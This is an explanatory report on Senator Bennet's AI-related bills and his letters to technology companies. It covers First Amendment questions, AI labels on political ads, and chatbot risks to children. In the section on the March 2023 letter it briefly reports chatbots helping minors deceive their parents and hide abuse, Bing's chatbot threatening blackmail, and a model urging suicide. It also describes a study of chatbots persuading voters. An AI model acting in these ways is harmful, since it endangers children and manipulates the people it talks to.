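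Competition and data rules would be easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Court upheld a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations, because Congress wanted to preserve competition rather than to favour particular views. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, accepting that Congress could act on its concerns about users' data. A rule that let people move their contacts and photos to a rival service would also have little to do with the views people express.

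Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech. Even if the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, a rule against helping users make a biological weapon would be much easier to defend than a rule against spreading misinformation.

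Bennet and Welch could reduce the risk by limiting the reports on "harmful content" to unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse images and criminal threats, and neutral statistics on how many posts a platform removed. The commission bill also has no equivalent of section 326 of the Communications Act, which denies the FCC "the power of censorship" over radio communications, and they could add one.

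The commission would also have to deal with Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The bill does not amend it, so a platform facing a private lawsuit over harmful posts would argue that Section 230 still applied. That protection probably would not cover content written by a company's own AI, so the commission's rules might be easier to enforce against a chatbot company than against a social network.

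### Could the commission require a design code for children?

The best evidence on whether the age-appropriate design code would survive comes from California. Its 2022 law, which drew on the British code, required online services likely to attract children to assess the risk that their designs would expose children to harmful material. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies act as censors for the state. The court sent the rest of the law back to the district court for closer review. In March 2025 the district court blocked the whole law again, and California appealed.

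Bennet and Welch left the content of the code to the commission, so it need not match California's law, and a court would mostly be judging the rules the commission wrote. Private accounts by default, limits on collecting a child's location and restrictions on night-time notifications would have a good chance of surviving, since they do not depend on what a post is about. A duty to keep children away from "harmful" posts does depend on that and would probably fail. The sponsors could help by writing this distinction into the bill.

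Civil liberties groups also object that a service cannot treat children differently without finding out who is a child. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued that California's law would push services to check the age of every visitor, including adults. A code that gave everyone the same privacy settings would avoid this problem, but companies would resist it because they earn money from adults' data.

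### Could the commission require age verification?

The leading decision on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the strict scrutiny Justice Elena Kagan favored in dissent.

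The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the challengers in the Texas case, argued that age checks would deter adults from seeing lawful material by making them identify themselves to sensitive websites. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that the checks exclude people without identity documents and create records that hackers can steal. These objections failed in Texas, but they have more force against age checks on social networks, where most content is lawful for children to see. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that a state has no general power to restrict the ideas children encounter.

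The Supreme Court has not decided whether governments can require age checks for social networks. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce such a law while the litigation continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November 2025 an appeals court voted 2–1 to let Florida enforce its limits on young teenagers' accounts. Both rulings are provisional.

The commission bill would probably survive, because it only tells the commission to start developing verification standards and does not require any company to use them. A later rule imposing them on pornography sites would have strong support from *Paxton*, but a rule for every social network or chatbot would be legally risky. If Congress wants such a rule, it should limit what companies can collect and require them to delete identity data after the check.

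### Which parts look secure?

| Part of the bill | Prospects |
|---|---|
| The commission's existence and ordinary rulemaking | Secure |
| Code Council | Secure while it only makes recommendations |
| Data portability and interoperability | Fairly secure |
| Commissioners' independence | Lost, although voting rules could restore some balance |
| Civil penalties and damages orders | Need redrafting to guarantee a jury |
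| Reports on harmful content | Need redrafting to avoid judgements about lawful speech |
| Authority over chatbots | Needs a clearer definition |
| Design code for children | Depends on the commission's rules and on unsettled law |
| Rules on recommendation systems | Depend on unsettled law and on the type of feed |
| Age checks for social networks and chatbots | Depend on unsettled law |

A defeat on one of these points would probably not invalidate the whole act. The bill has no severability clause telling judges to keep the valid parts if they strike down others, but courts usually try to do that anyway. Adding one would be a sensible precaution.

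## What would Bennet's other AI bills do?

Bennet sponsored three smaller AI bills and cosponsored a fourth within six weeks in the spring of 2023. Amy Klobuchar introduced the fourth, on political advertising, and Bennet joined it the same day. None of the four would have created a regulator for AI companies, and none left committee before that Congress ended in January 2025.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | Who would carry it out | Expiry |
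|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSESS AI Act | 27 April 2023 | Bennet alone | A task force chosen by the president | 18 months after the task force begins |
| Oversee Emerging Technology Act | 11 May 2023 | Bennet alone | The heads of federal agencies | None |
| REAL Political Advertisements Act | 15 May 2023 | Klobuchar (lead), Booker and Bennet; Welch joined later | The Federal Election Commission | None |
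| Global Technology Leadership Act | 8 June 2023 | Bennet (lead), Todd Young and Mark Warner | A new office in the executive branch | None, but money for one year only |

### Which political ads would need an AI notice?

In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released a video, made entirely with AI, that imagined a second Biden term. The following week Yvette Clarke, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced a bill on AI in political advertising, according to Nextgov's *House Bill Mandates Disclosure of AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023). Two weeks later Klobuchar, who then chaired the Senate Rules Committee, introduced the Senate version with Bennet and Booker. Bennet, who sits on that committee, argued in *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023) that campaigns were already using the new tools, "with huge implications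 for our democracy".

The U.S. Senate's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) would add one requirement to the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main law on money in federal elections. Political ads containing an image or video footage made "in whole or in part" with generative AI would have to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure of its use.

The requirement would apply to the ads that already need a "paid for by" notice. These include ads by political committees, ads by anyone else that call for a candidate's election or defeat, and "electioneering communications", which are currently broadcast, cable and satellite ads that mention a federal candidate shortly before an election. The bill would extend this last category to ads placed or promoted for a fee on large online platforms, meaning those that sell political ads and have at least 50 million American visitors in most months.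 If an advocacy group paid a social network to show a fake video of a senator running for re-election in October, the video would need a notice even if it never mentioned voting.

The bill would not cover most unpaid posts. A supporter who made a fake video of a candidate and posted it for free would have no duty to label it, however many people shared it. The Republican committee's video might also have been exempt if the committee had only posted it on its own channel, because the FEC generally applies its notice rules to online videos only when someone pays to place them. The committee did label the video voluntarily, in small print.

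### What counts as AI-generated content?

The bill's test does not depend on how much AI an advertiser uses or whether the result misleads anyone. A campaign that used generative AI to extend a blue sky behind its candidate would need the same notice as one that fabricated footage of its opponent taking a bribe. If most ads carried the notice, voters would learn little from it.

The bill also doesn't cover some of the most deceptive material. It applies to images and video footage but not sound, so a radio ad with a cloned voice would need no notice, even though the bill specifies how long a notice in an audio ad should last. It also excludes AI-written text and misleading clips edited with ordinary software.

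The FEC would have 120 days after enactment to write a rule that defines AI-generated content, sets criteria for identifying it and sets requirements for the wording of the notice. The commissioners could perhaps define the term to exclude trivial edits, although the phrase "in whole or in part" would make that harder to defend in court. Advertisers would have had to comply with the notice requirement from 1 January 2024, even if the FEC had not finished the rule.

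### What would the notice say, and who would be liable?

The notice would only have to state that the ad contains such an image or footage. It would not have to identify which part, or explain whether the scene happened. The bill describes formats that would automatically count as clear and conspicuous:

- In a text or graphic ad, the letters are at least as large as most of the other text, and the notice meets the existing rules on layout and colour contrast.
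- In an audio ad, a speaker reads the notice clearly at the beginning or end for at least three seconds.
- In a video ad with sound, the notice appears in writing for at least four seconds and a speaker also reads it, again at the beginning or end.

A viewer who skipped the last few seconds of a video could easily miss the notice. A label shown during the AI-generated footage would do more to prevent deception, but the bill does not require one.

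Whoever paid for the ad would be liable, as under the existing notice rules. The company that made the AI tool and the platform or television station that showed the ad would have no duty. The bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FEC's ordinary procedure, in which the agency investigates complaints, tries to reach a settlement and, if that fails, sues in federal court. Because a court would impose the penalty, the bill would avoid the jury problem that threatens the commission bill's fines.

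Complaints to the FEC often take longer to resolve than the campaign lasts, so a winning candidate who ran an unlabelled fake a week before the election would face any consequences long after taking office. The FEC has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and it needs four members for a quorum and four votes to open an investigation. It had no quorum from the end of April 2025 through the end of that year, so it could not have opened an investigation or adopted the rule the bill requires during that time.

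The notice is likely to survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than most of the commission's possible rules on content. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld the notice requirements for electioneering ads by eight votes to one. An AI notice is also factual, and it does not stop anyone from running the ad. A court could still object to its length, since a spoken three-second notice takes up a fifth of a 15-second ad.

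It is less certain that the rule would help voters. Scott Babwah Brennen, who endorsed the commission bill in 2022, later tested AI labels on political ads with colleagues at New York University. They found that the labels hurt the candidate who ran the ad even when the use of AI was harmless. A broad rule like this one could therefore discourage campaigns from using AI in cheap and honest ways, which matter most to candidates with little money. Supporters could answer that voters are entitled to the information and can decide for themselves whether to care.

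### What have Congress and the regulators done since?

LegiScan's *US SB1596* shows no progress for the bill beyond its referral to the Rules Committee, and the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the House version as defunct. Senators instead moved to two newer proposals that both address some of the objections to the original bill.

Klobuchar wrote the more direct replacement, the AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. According to FedScoop, the FEC would set criteria for when an ad contains content "substantially generated by" AI, so minor edits should not trigger a disclaimer. The FEC would also have to deal with violations promptly. Murkowski called the bill "pretty simple" because a campaign would need a disclaimer only when it used AI in a significant way.

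The other proposal, described in Reuters' *Bipartisan push to ban deceptive AI-generated ads in US elections*, would ban AI content that falsely depicts candidates in order to influence federal elections. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the bill, and Bennet was not among them. A ban would deal with the worst cases better than a notice would, but it would face a much harder First Amendment test because someone would have to decide which depictions are false and which are satire.

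The Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, but the full Senate passed neither. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House version of the ban in the following Congress, according to the law firm Steptoe's list of federal AI bills (2026).

The FEC could have acted without a new law, and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it to do so in 2023. In September 2024 the agency declined to write a rule on AI and instead issued an interpretation saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. That ban mainly bars candidates from pretending to speak for an opponent, so an ad that names its sponsor may not violate it even if the ad shows a fabricated video of the opponent. The interpretation also doesn't require labels on AI-generated content.

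The FCC went further on phone calls than on advertising. In February 2024 it ruled on AI voices in automated calls, after New Hampshire voters received a call shortly before the state's presidential primary in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged Democrats not to vote. The agency later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would not have covered the call because it had no images.

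In July 2024 the FCC proposed that television and radio stations ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, tell the audience. The proposal covered cable and satellite services too, but not online platforms, over which the FCC has no such authority. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who voted against it, became chairman in January 2025, before the FCC had adopted a final rule.

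Some companies have their own disclosure requirements. In September 2023, Google announced that election advertisers would have to disclose AI-generated content. Senator Amy Klobuchar called this "a step in the right direction" but said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Bennet had written to technology companies three months before Google's announcement, asking them to label AI-generated content.

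### What have the states done?

The states have done far more than Congress about AI-generated election material, and more than half of them have passed laws on it. Texas made some deceptive election videos a crime in 2019, and Minnesota adopted a ban in 2023. Most of the other states require disclosure. Colorado's 2024 law requires a notice on deepfakes of candidates (realistic fakes of their image or voice) and lets candidates sue over violations.

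The drafting of such a law can decide whether it survives in court. In 2024 California restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law that October. The law required the label to be as large as the largest text in a video, and the judge noted that it would have filled the whole screen on Kohls's video. He left in place a simpler notice requirement for audio. Bennet and Klobuchar's proposal is milder because it requires letters only as large as most of the other text and covers only paid political advertising.

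State laws may also be weakest in federal elections, which Bennet's bill was about. The Federal Election Campaign Act displaces some state laws on these elections, so a Senate campaign could argue that a state cannot require a notice on its ads. Trump's December 2025 order, which Bennet objected to, also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal notice requirement would avoid both problems for federal elections, but notice rules for governor's or mayor's races would still depend on state law.

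### How would the government oversee its own use of AI?

Two of the bills Bennet wrote alone deal with the federal government's own use of AI. Agencies use AI to screen benefit claims, identify travellers and search for criminal suspects, and a mistake can deprive someone of a payment or their freedom. In *Bennet Introduces Legislation to Stand Up An AI Task Force* (2023), his office argued that the government should "lead by example". Bennet's one-page summary of the ASSESS AI Act argued that existing guidance, including a White House blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", did not give agencies and Congress a specific roadmap.

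Under the U.S. Senate's *ASSESS AI Act* (2023), the president would have 90 days to appoint a task force to look for gaps in the law and recommend reforms. Its members would include:

- the heads of the White House budget and science offices, or their deputies;
- three cabinet secretaries, for health, transport and housing;
- the chairs of the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission;
- the privacy and civil liberties officers of ten departments and agencies;
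- between six and ten people from civil society, industry and universities.

Including the other posts the bill names, the task force would have at least 30 members. Outsiders would hold at most about a third of the seats, and recommendations would need a majority vote, so an administration that disliked a proposal could probably block it.

The task force would have to recommend baseline standards for the government's use of facial recognition and other biometric identification, such as identifying people by their voice or walk. Its recommendations would also cover audits, risk reports, the application of anti-discrimination law, and contract terms for the AI that agencies buy. Federal agencies would have 30 days to answer its requests for data. The task force could hold hearings, but the bill does not mention subpoenas, and nobody would have to adopt its recommendations.

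An interim report would be due after one year and a final report after 18 months. The task force would then disband, so it could not check whether agencies had followed its advice. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Bennet introduced it, the final report would have been due by late January 2025, just after Trump returned to office, and his administration would have received advice written mostly by Biden administration officials.

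The bill also sets loose limits on corporate influence. A company could lend an employee to the task force for up to 18 months at its own expense. Federal ethics rules would apply to that employee, but an AI developer's employee could still help draft recommendations on how the government should audit the developer's products. The chair could also consult companies without following the federal advisory committee law, which generally requires open meetings.

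The **Oversee Emerging Technology Act** is much shorter. Bennet argued for it in *Bennet Introduces Legislation to Ensure Responsible Use of Emerging Technologies* (2023), saying that each agency should have a senior official who can advise on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. He called the lack of such an official "a clear accountability gap".

The *Oversee Emerging Technology Act* (2023) would apply to the main federal departments and intelligence agencies that are "substantially engaged" in developing, using or overseeing emerging technology. The head of each agency would choose a senior official to advise on responsible use, contribute to purchasing policy and work with other agencies. The president would have 180 days to tell Congress which agencies had done so. The officials could not block a purchase or switch off a system, and the bill has no penalty for an agency that appoints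 nobody. An agency could give the title to someone who already has a full-time job.

The American Institute of Physics's record of the *Oversee Emerging Technology Act* lists no cosponsors and no action after introduction. The White House has since done much of what Bennet wanted through guidance instead of a statute. Biden's budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers in March 2024, and Trump's budget office kept the position in its April 2025 guidance. The bill would still add something, because the budget office's instructions do not cover the intelligence agencies and a later president could withdraw them.

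### How would the United States compare its technology with China's?

The **Global Technology Leadership Act** concerns national security more than regulation. Bennet introduced it with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Intelligence Committee. In *The Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023), Bennet's office pointed out that the Defense Department compares American ships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but no federal body does the same for AI or quantum computing.

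The bill would create an Office of Global Competition Analysis to make these comparisons. The president's advisers on science, economics and national security would jointly set its priorities, and it would have to work through a federally funded or university research centre. Its studies would cover supply chains, skilled workers, access to finance and American dependence on rivals' technology. The U.S. Senate's *Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023) would give the office access to other agencies' data on written request and let it buy commercial data. The office could ask companies for information but could not compel them to provide it.

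The office would report to Congress every year. The bill authorised $20 million for fiscal year 2024, a small amount for a federal programme, and nothing for later years, so the office would depend on Congress to keep renewing its funding.

In 2022, Bennet announced an earlier version of the bill with Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and hoped to attach it to the annual intelligence bill, according to *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2022), from Warner's office. Sasse left the Senate in January 2023, and Young replaced him as the Republican sponsor. Bennet and Young were still promoting the office at a Washington think tank in January 2024, according to Government Executive's *Senate duo advocates for a new federal office* (2024). AIP records no action on the 2023 bill after its introduction.

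In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation partly filled this gap by publishing a comparison of American models with those from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Such tests measure what models can do today. The office Bennet proposed would also have examined the chips, money and engineers behind the models, which are better indicators of who will lead in five years.

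### What has Bennet sponsored since 2023?

In December 2025, Bennet joined Chris Coons, Todd Young and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, to introduce the Digital Trade Promotion Act. The bill concerns international trade in digital goods and services (*Bennet, Coons, Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen American Leadership*, 2025) and is not mainly about AI.

Four other senators have introduced a more specific bill on children and chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* describes the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent before a child uses a chatbot, let parents read the conversations and prohibit targeted advertising to children. Bennet's commission bill addresses the same problem through an age-appropriate design code, but would leave such details to the commissioners. None of his four smaller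 bills from 2023 would regulate AI's effects on employment or the electricity and water that data centres use.

Bennet's most important recent proposal is the plan he released with Welch in September 2026. According to the announcement on his website, the plan aims to prevent "catastrophic AI risk," and the Federal Digital Commission would review frontier models before release and could pause a release. The 2023 text lacks these powers, which is its largest gap on AI. The new plan brings Bennet much closer to the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023.

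### Which of the smaller bills depend on the commission?

Three of the four bills could work without the new commission, so Congress could pass any of them while it debated the commission. The FEC would enforce the advertising notice, agency heads would appoint the technology officials, and the competition office would answer to the White House. The commission would also be a poor substitute for the advertising bill, because its rules would apply to platforms, while the notice requirement would apply to the campaigns that pay for the ads.

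The ASSESS AI Act is the exception, because its task force would have to consider whether the government needed a new body to oversee AI, and what powers, structure and funding that body would require. But the bill focuses mainly on an office that would supervise federal agencies' use of AI, including commercial products they buy, while the commission bill is aimed at companies that serve the public. If Congress followed both, it could create two new AI bodies.

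The task force would also have to review efforts to regulate commercial AI and could recommend institutional changes to support them. This review could have supported Bennet's case for a commission by giving Congress an official account of what the FTC and other agencies could not do, which his case still lacks. He reintroduced the commission bill three weeks after introducing the ASSESS AI Act, without waiting for the review.

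## What did Bennet ask technology companies, and what did they answer?

Bennet did not need a committee's permission to question companies himself. He asked them how they protected children from chatbots, how they labelled AI-generated content and how many moderators they employed. His questions are all public, but the answers are much harder to find. Bennet described some of them briefly in an interview, and Meta responded to one letter through a comment to a news site. His main letters on these subjects were:

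| Date | Signed by | Sent to | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Bennet | OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Chatbots and children |
| 29 June 2023 | Bennet | Meta, Twitter, OpenAI, TikTok, Alphabet, Microsoft, Stability AI, Midjourney, Anthropic | Labels on AI-generated content |
| 17 October 2023 | Bennet | X, Meta, TikTok, Alphabet | False content about the Israel–Hamas war |
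| 15 March 2024 | Bennet | X, Meta, TikTok, Alphabet | Elections in 2024 |
| 20 August 2025 (released) | Ten senators, including Bennet | Meta | Chatbots and children |

### March 2023: chatbots and children

Bennet wrote his first letter on chatbots less than four months after ChatGPT's release. By then, Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, Snap had added one called My AI to Snapchat, and Alphabet and Meta had announced plans of their own. In the letter, Bennet accused Snap of rushing to enrol children in a "social experiment" (Senator Michael Bennet's office, 2023).

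Most of Bennet's evidence concerned My AI. A Washington Post reporter had posed as a 15-year-old whose parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, and the chatbot suggested ways to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. In other tests, My AI explained how a child could hide a bruise before a visit from child protection officers, and how a 13-year-old girl could lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Nextgov's *‘Alarming Content’ from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says* credited the test about the trip to the Post's reporter, but Bennet credited it to researchers, citing a post by Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against manipulative technology.

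Bennet also mentioned Bing's chatbot, which had declared its love for a New York Times reporter and threatened to blackmail a professor, and an older OpenAI model that had urged a test account to commit suicide.

These examples showed what the chatbots could produce, but not how often children received such answers, because they all came from adults, most of whom were testing the products. Bennet also cited a government survey in which 57 percent of teenage girls had felt persistently sad or hopeless. The survey was from 2021, before any of these chatbots existed, so it supported his point that teenagers were vulnerable but could not show that chatbots had made them so.

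He put five questions to each company, with a deadline of 28 April:

- What safety features for younger users did it have or plan?
- Had it assessed the possible harms to younger users before releasing its chatbot, and what had it done about them?
- How did it audit the models behind its chatbots, and could the public see the audits?
- What data did it collect and keep from younger users' conversations?
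- How many staff worked on responsible deployment, and how many of those specialised in younger users and had a background in AI ethics?

The question about assessments was the most useful because a company that had rushed its launch would have to describe its assessment or admit it had not done one.

In May, Bennet told Axios that he had just received some replies. Some companies said they were thinking the problem through and setting up "bureaucratic ways" to deal with it, which he did not find very convincing. Others said they needed "some outside eyes" on their work. He did not say which company gave which answer. He remained "completely unpersuaded" that the industry knew how generative AI would affect children.

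The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, made more progress on the same question. It began investigating My AI in June 2023. That October it issued a preliminary notice that Snap might have failed to properly assess the chatbot's privacy risks to children, and warned that it could stop Snap from offering My AI in the UK. Snap then carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. In January 2025, almost two years after Bennet's letter, the FTC referred a complaint to the US Justice Department about My AI's alleged risks to young users.

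### June 2023: labels on AI-generated content

Bennet's second letter addressed a gap in the political advertising bill he had joined six weeks earlier, which covered paid ads but not most ordinary posts. The recipients included Anthropic, Stability AI and Midjourney, although his press release, *Bennet Urges Digital Platforms and AI Developers to Label AI-Generated Content* (2023), did not name them. Midjourney's software had made one of the images he cited, a picture of Pope Francis in a white down jacket.

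Bennet was more worried about a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, which had gone viral in May and briefly pushed down the stock market. He also pointed out that an official campaign account of Ron DeSantis, then a Republican candidate for president, had shared images that experts thought were AI-generated, and that accounts supporting Donald Trump had posted AI-generated content about his rivals.

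Bennet wanted AI developers to mark images and videos when their systems created them, and platforms to show clear labels when users posted them. If users failed to label their own posts, platforms should do it for them. In the full letter, which Senator Michael Bennet's office (2023) published, he acknowledged that several companies had started work on this, but he called their measures "easily bypassed or alarmingly reliant on voluntary compliance". There were four main methods, and each had a weakness:

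- A visible watermark is a mark that people can see. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 put a small one in the corner of each picture, which a user could simply crop out.
- An invisible watermark is a pattern in the image that software can detect but people cannot see. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion added one by default. But Stable Diffusion was open source, so a user could remove the part of the code that added it.
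- Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the image, such as a note that AI made it. Midjourney, Google and the picture agency Shutterstock had promised to add it. Viewers never see the note unless a platform reads it and displays a label, and a screenshot creates a new file without it.
- Self-disclosure means that the person who posts the content declares that it is AI-generated. Google relied on this for images made with other companies' tools, although people who want to deceive have the least reason to disclose anything.

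Bennet gave the companies until 31 July to answer. He asked developers what they did about users who removed the marks, how they tested a model's ability to persuade and manipulate people before release, and when they would delay a release because of the results. He asked platforms how many pieces of AI-generated content they had identified in 2022 and early 2023, and how many of those they had removed or labelled. These numbers would help show whether the platforms could detect AI content.

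It is not clear how many companies replied. Ten days before the deadline, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Five of them had received Bennet's letter, but the White House negotiated the promises itself, and there is no evidence that the letter influenced the promises. When Bennet wrote to four of the platforms about elections the following March, he again asked what tools they had for detecting AI-generated content and did not mention any earlier answers.

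### How reliably do platforms label AI content now?

The technical standards have improved since 2023. Many companies now use Content Credentials, digitally signed metadata that records where a file came from and makes tampering easier to detect. OpenAI began adding it to images in February 2024, and that May TikTok began reading it to label AI content from other companies. Google designed its invisible watermark, SynthID, to survive cropping and compression.

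Even so, tests in 2025 found that most AI content reached users without a label. That October, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent of them, and Pinterest, the best performer, labelled just over half. Google and Meta did not reliably label even content made with their own tools.

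The same month, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video it had made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file contained Content Credentials. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many viewers would not look. A test of one video cannot show how often each platform fails, but it does show that the main obstacle is no longer technical, since the information was in the file and most of the platforms did not pass it on.

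Determined users can also remove the marks. Websites that erased the visible moving watermark on Sora's videos appeared within days of Sora 2's release in 2025. That year researchers at the University of Waterloo demonstrated software that could remove several kinds of invisible watermark without information about how they worked. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers who had compared 60 combinations of methods recommended linking signed metadata to an invisible watermark, so that one could remain if someone removed the other.

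AI labels can also cause false alarms. Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2024, and photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had retouched with ordinary editing software. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" two months later. The political advertising bill's broad notice requirement could lead to similar complaints.

Bennet's concern about official political accounts has proved justified. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted a video on X in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer spoke words that the real Schumer had said only in an interview with a reporter. The committee included a small notice, but X left the video up without adding a warning, despite its policy on misleading synthetic media.

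Some governments no longer rely on companies' promises. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. Starting in January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the information about a file's origin. If the state enforces it, this rule will come close to what Bennet asked platforms to do voluntarily in 2023.

### October 2023 and March 2024: war and elections

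Ten days after Hamas attacked Israel, Bennet wrote to X, Meta, TikTok and Alphabet about false content on the war. According to *Bennet Pushes Tech Companies to Crack Down on Disinformation Amid Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), from his office, he argued that the platforms' algorithms had amplified deceptive posts, including a claim that Ukraine had supplied weapons to Hamas. Much of the false content had little to do with AI. Siddiqui (2023), in *U.S. lawmaker seeks answers from Meta, X, Google, TikTok*, listed altered documents and footage from older conflicts and video games.

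His letter on elections to the same four companies, dated 15 March 2024, gave much more attention to AI. More than 70 countries were due to vote that year. The text, in *Bennet Urges Social Media CEOs to Prepare for 2024 Global Elections* (2024), cites these examples, among others:

- A network of TikTok accounts had used AI-generated voices to spread conspiracy theories, in videos with more than 330 million views.
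- Facebook had carried more than 100 AI-generated videos of Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister.
- Voters in New Hampshire had received the robocall with a cloned voice of President Biden.
- Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio clip had seemed to show Michal Šimečka, an opposition leader, plotting to buy votes.

Bennet also listed cases that did not depend on AI, including around 40 fake news sites in Mexico. One of their claims was that Claudia Sheinbaum, the leading candidate for president, was born in Bulgaria and therefore could not hold the office.

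The press release linked the letter to a "troubling wave of layoffs" in the social media industry that threatened election safety and content moderation, the work of enforcing a platform's rules on what users post. Bennet did not mention the layoffs in the letter, but he asked for figures that would have shown their effects. For each country, he asked how many moderators worked in each language and how many were contractors. For India he listed 22 languages, including Assamese and Dogri. He also asked whether outside election experts had reviewed the companies' policies.

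The companies had until 12 April to reply, a week before voting began in India, so even a candid answer would have come too late to change much there. Again, it is unclear what they told him.

Regulators elsewhere already had some of this information because they could require companies to provide it. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In their first reports, in late 2023, X listed about 2,300 moderators for the EU and TikTok about 6,100. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator published figures that X had supplied in response to a legal notice. According to those figures, after Elon Musk bought the company, it cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30 percent and the engineers who worked on safety by 80 percent.

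### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

Researchers who studied the 2024 elections mostly found that AI mattered less than Bennet and many others had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though it thought such content had inflamed political debate. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's main elections. Meta had an interest in that finding, and the figure covers only posts that fact-checkers reviewed.

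Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. They found that half, such as a campaign translating a candidate's speech, involved no intention to deceive. For the deceptive half, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. A fake video that a Russian operation produced a few weeks before the American vote illustrates their point. It showed someone destroying mail ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania, and the operation apparently made it by staging the scene.

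Slovakia was Bennet's most striking example, and he noted that Šimečka lost to "his Russia-friendly rival Robert Fico". He did not claim outright that the clip decided the election, and there is only weak evidence that it did. Fico's party won by about five percentage points, and nobody has measured how many voters the recording reached or persuaded. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that commentators had exaggerated the clip's role and paid too little attention to Slovak voters' distrust of institutions and to politicians who spread pro-Russian messages.

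Romania, also on Bennet's list of countries with elections that year, better supports his complaint about platforms. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The main concern was networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes. With enough moderators who knew Romanian, TikTok might have noticed the campaign earlier.

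These studies are limited because researchers can count public posts but not private messages, and a small effect in a close election would be almost impossible to detect. They also looked mostly at fake images, audio and video, whereas Bennet's June 2023 letter had quoted Sam Altman's fear of "one-on-one interactive disinformation", in which a chatbot argues with each voter individually. Hause Lin and colleagues tested a version of this before the 2024 American election and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. A chatbot instructed to argue for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually find for political advertising. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many voters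 would not do, so the experiments are better evidence of what chatbots can do than of what they did in 2024.

### August 2025: the joint letter to Meta

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, organised a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and Bennet signed it. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Katie Britt of Alabama, also signed, as did six other Democrats: Chris Coons, Chris Van Hollen, Ron Wyden, Ruben Gallego, Amy Klobuchar and Peter Welch. The full text is in *Bennet, Schatz, Colleagues Press Meta for Safeguards Around Children’s Engagement* (2025), from Bennet's office.

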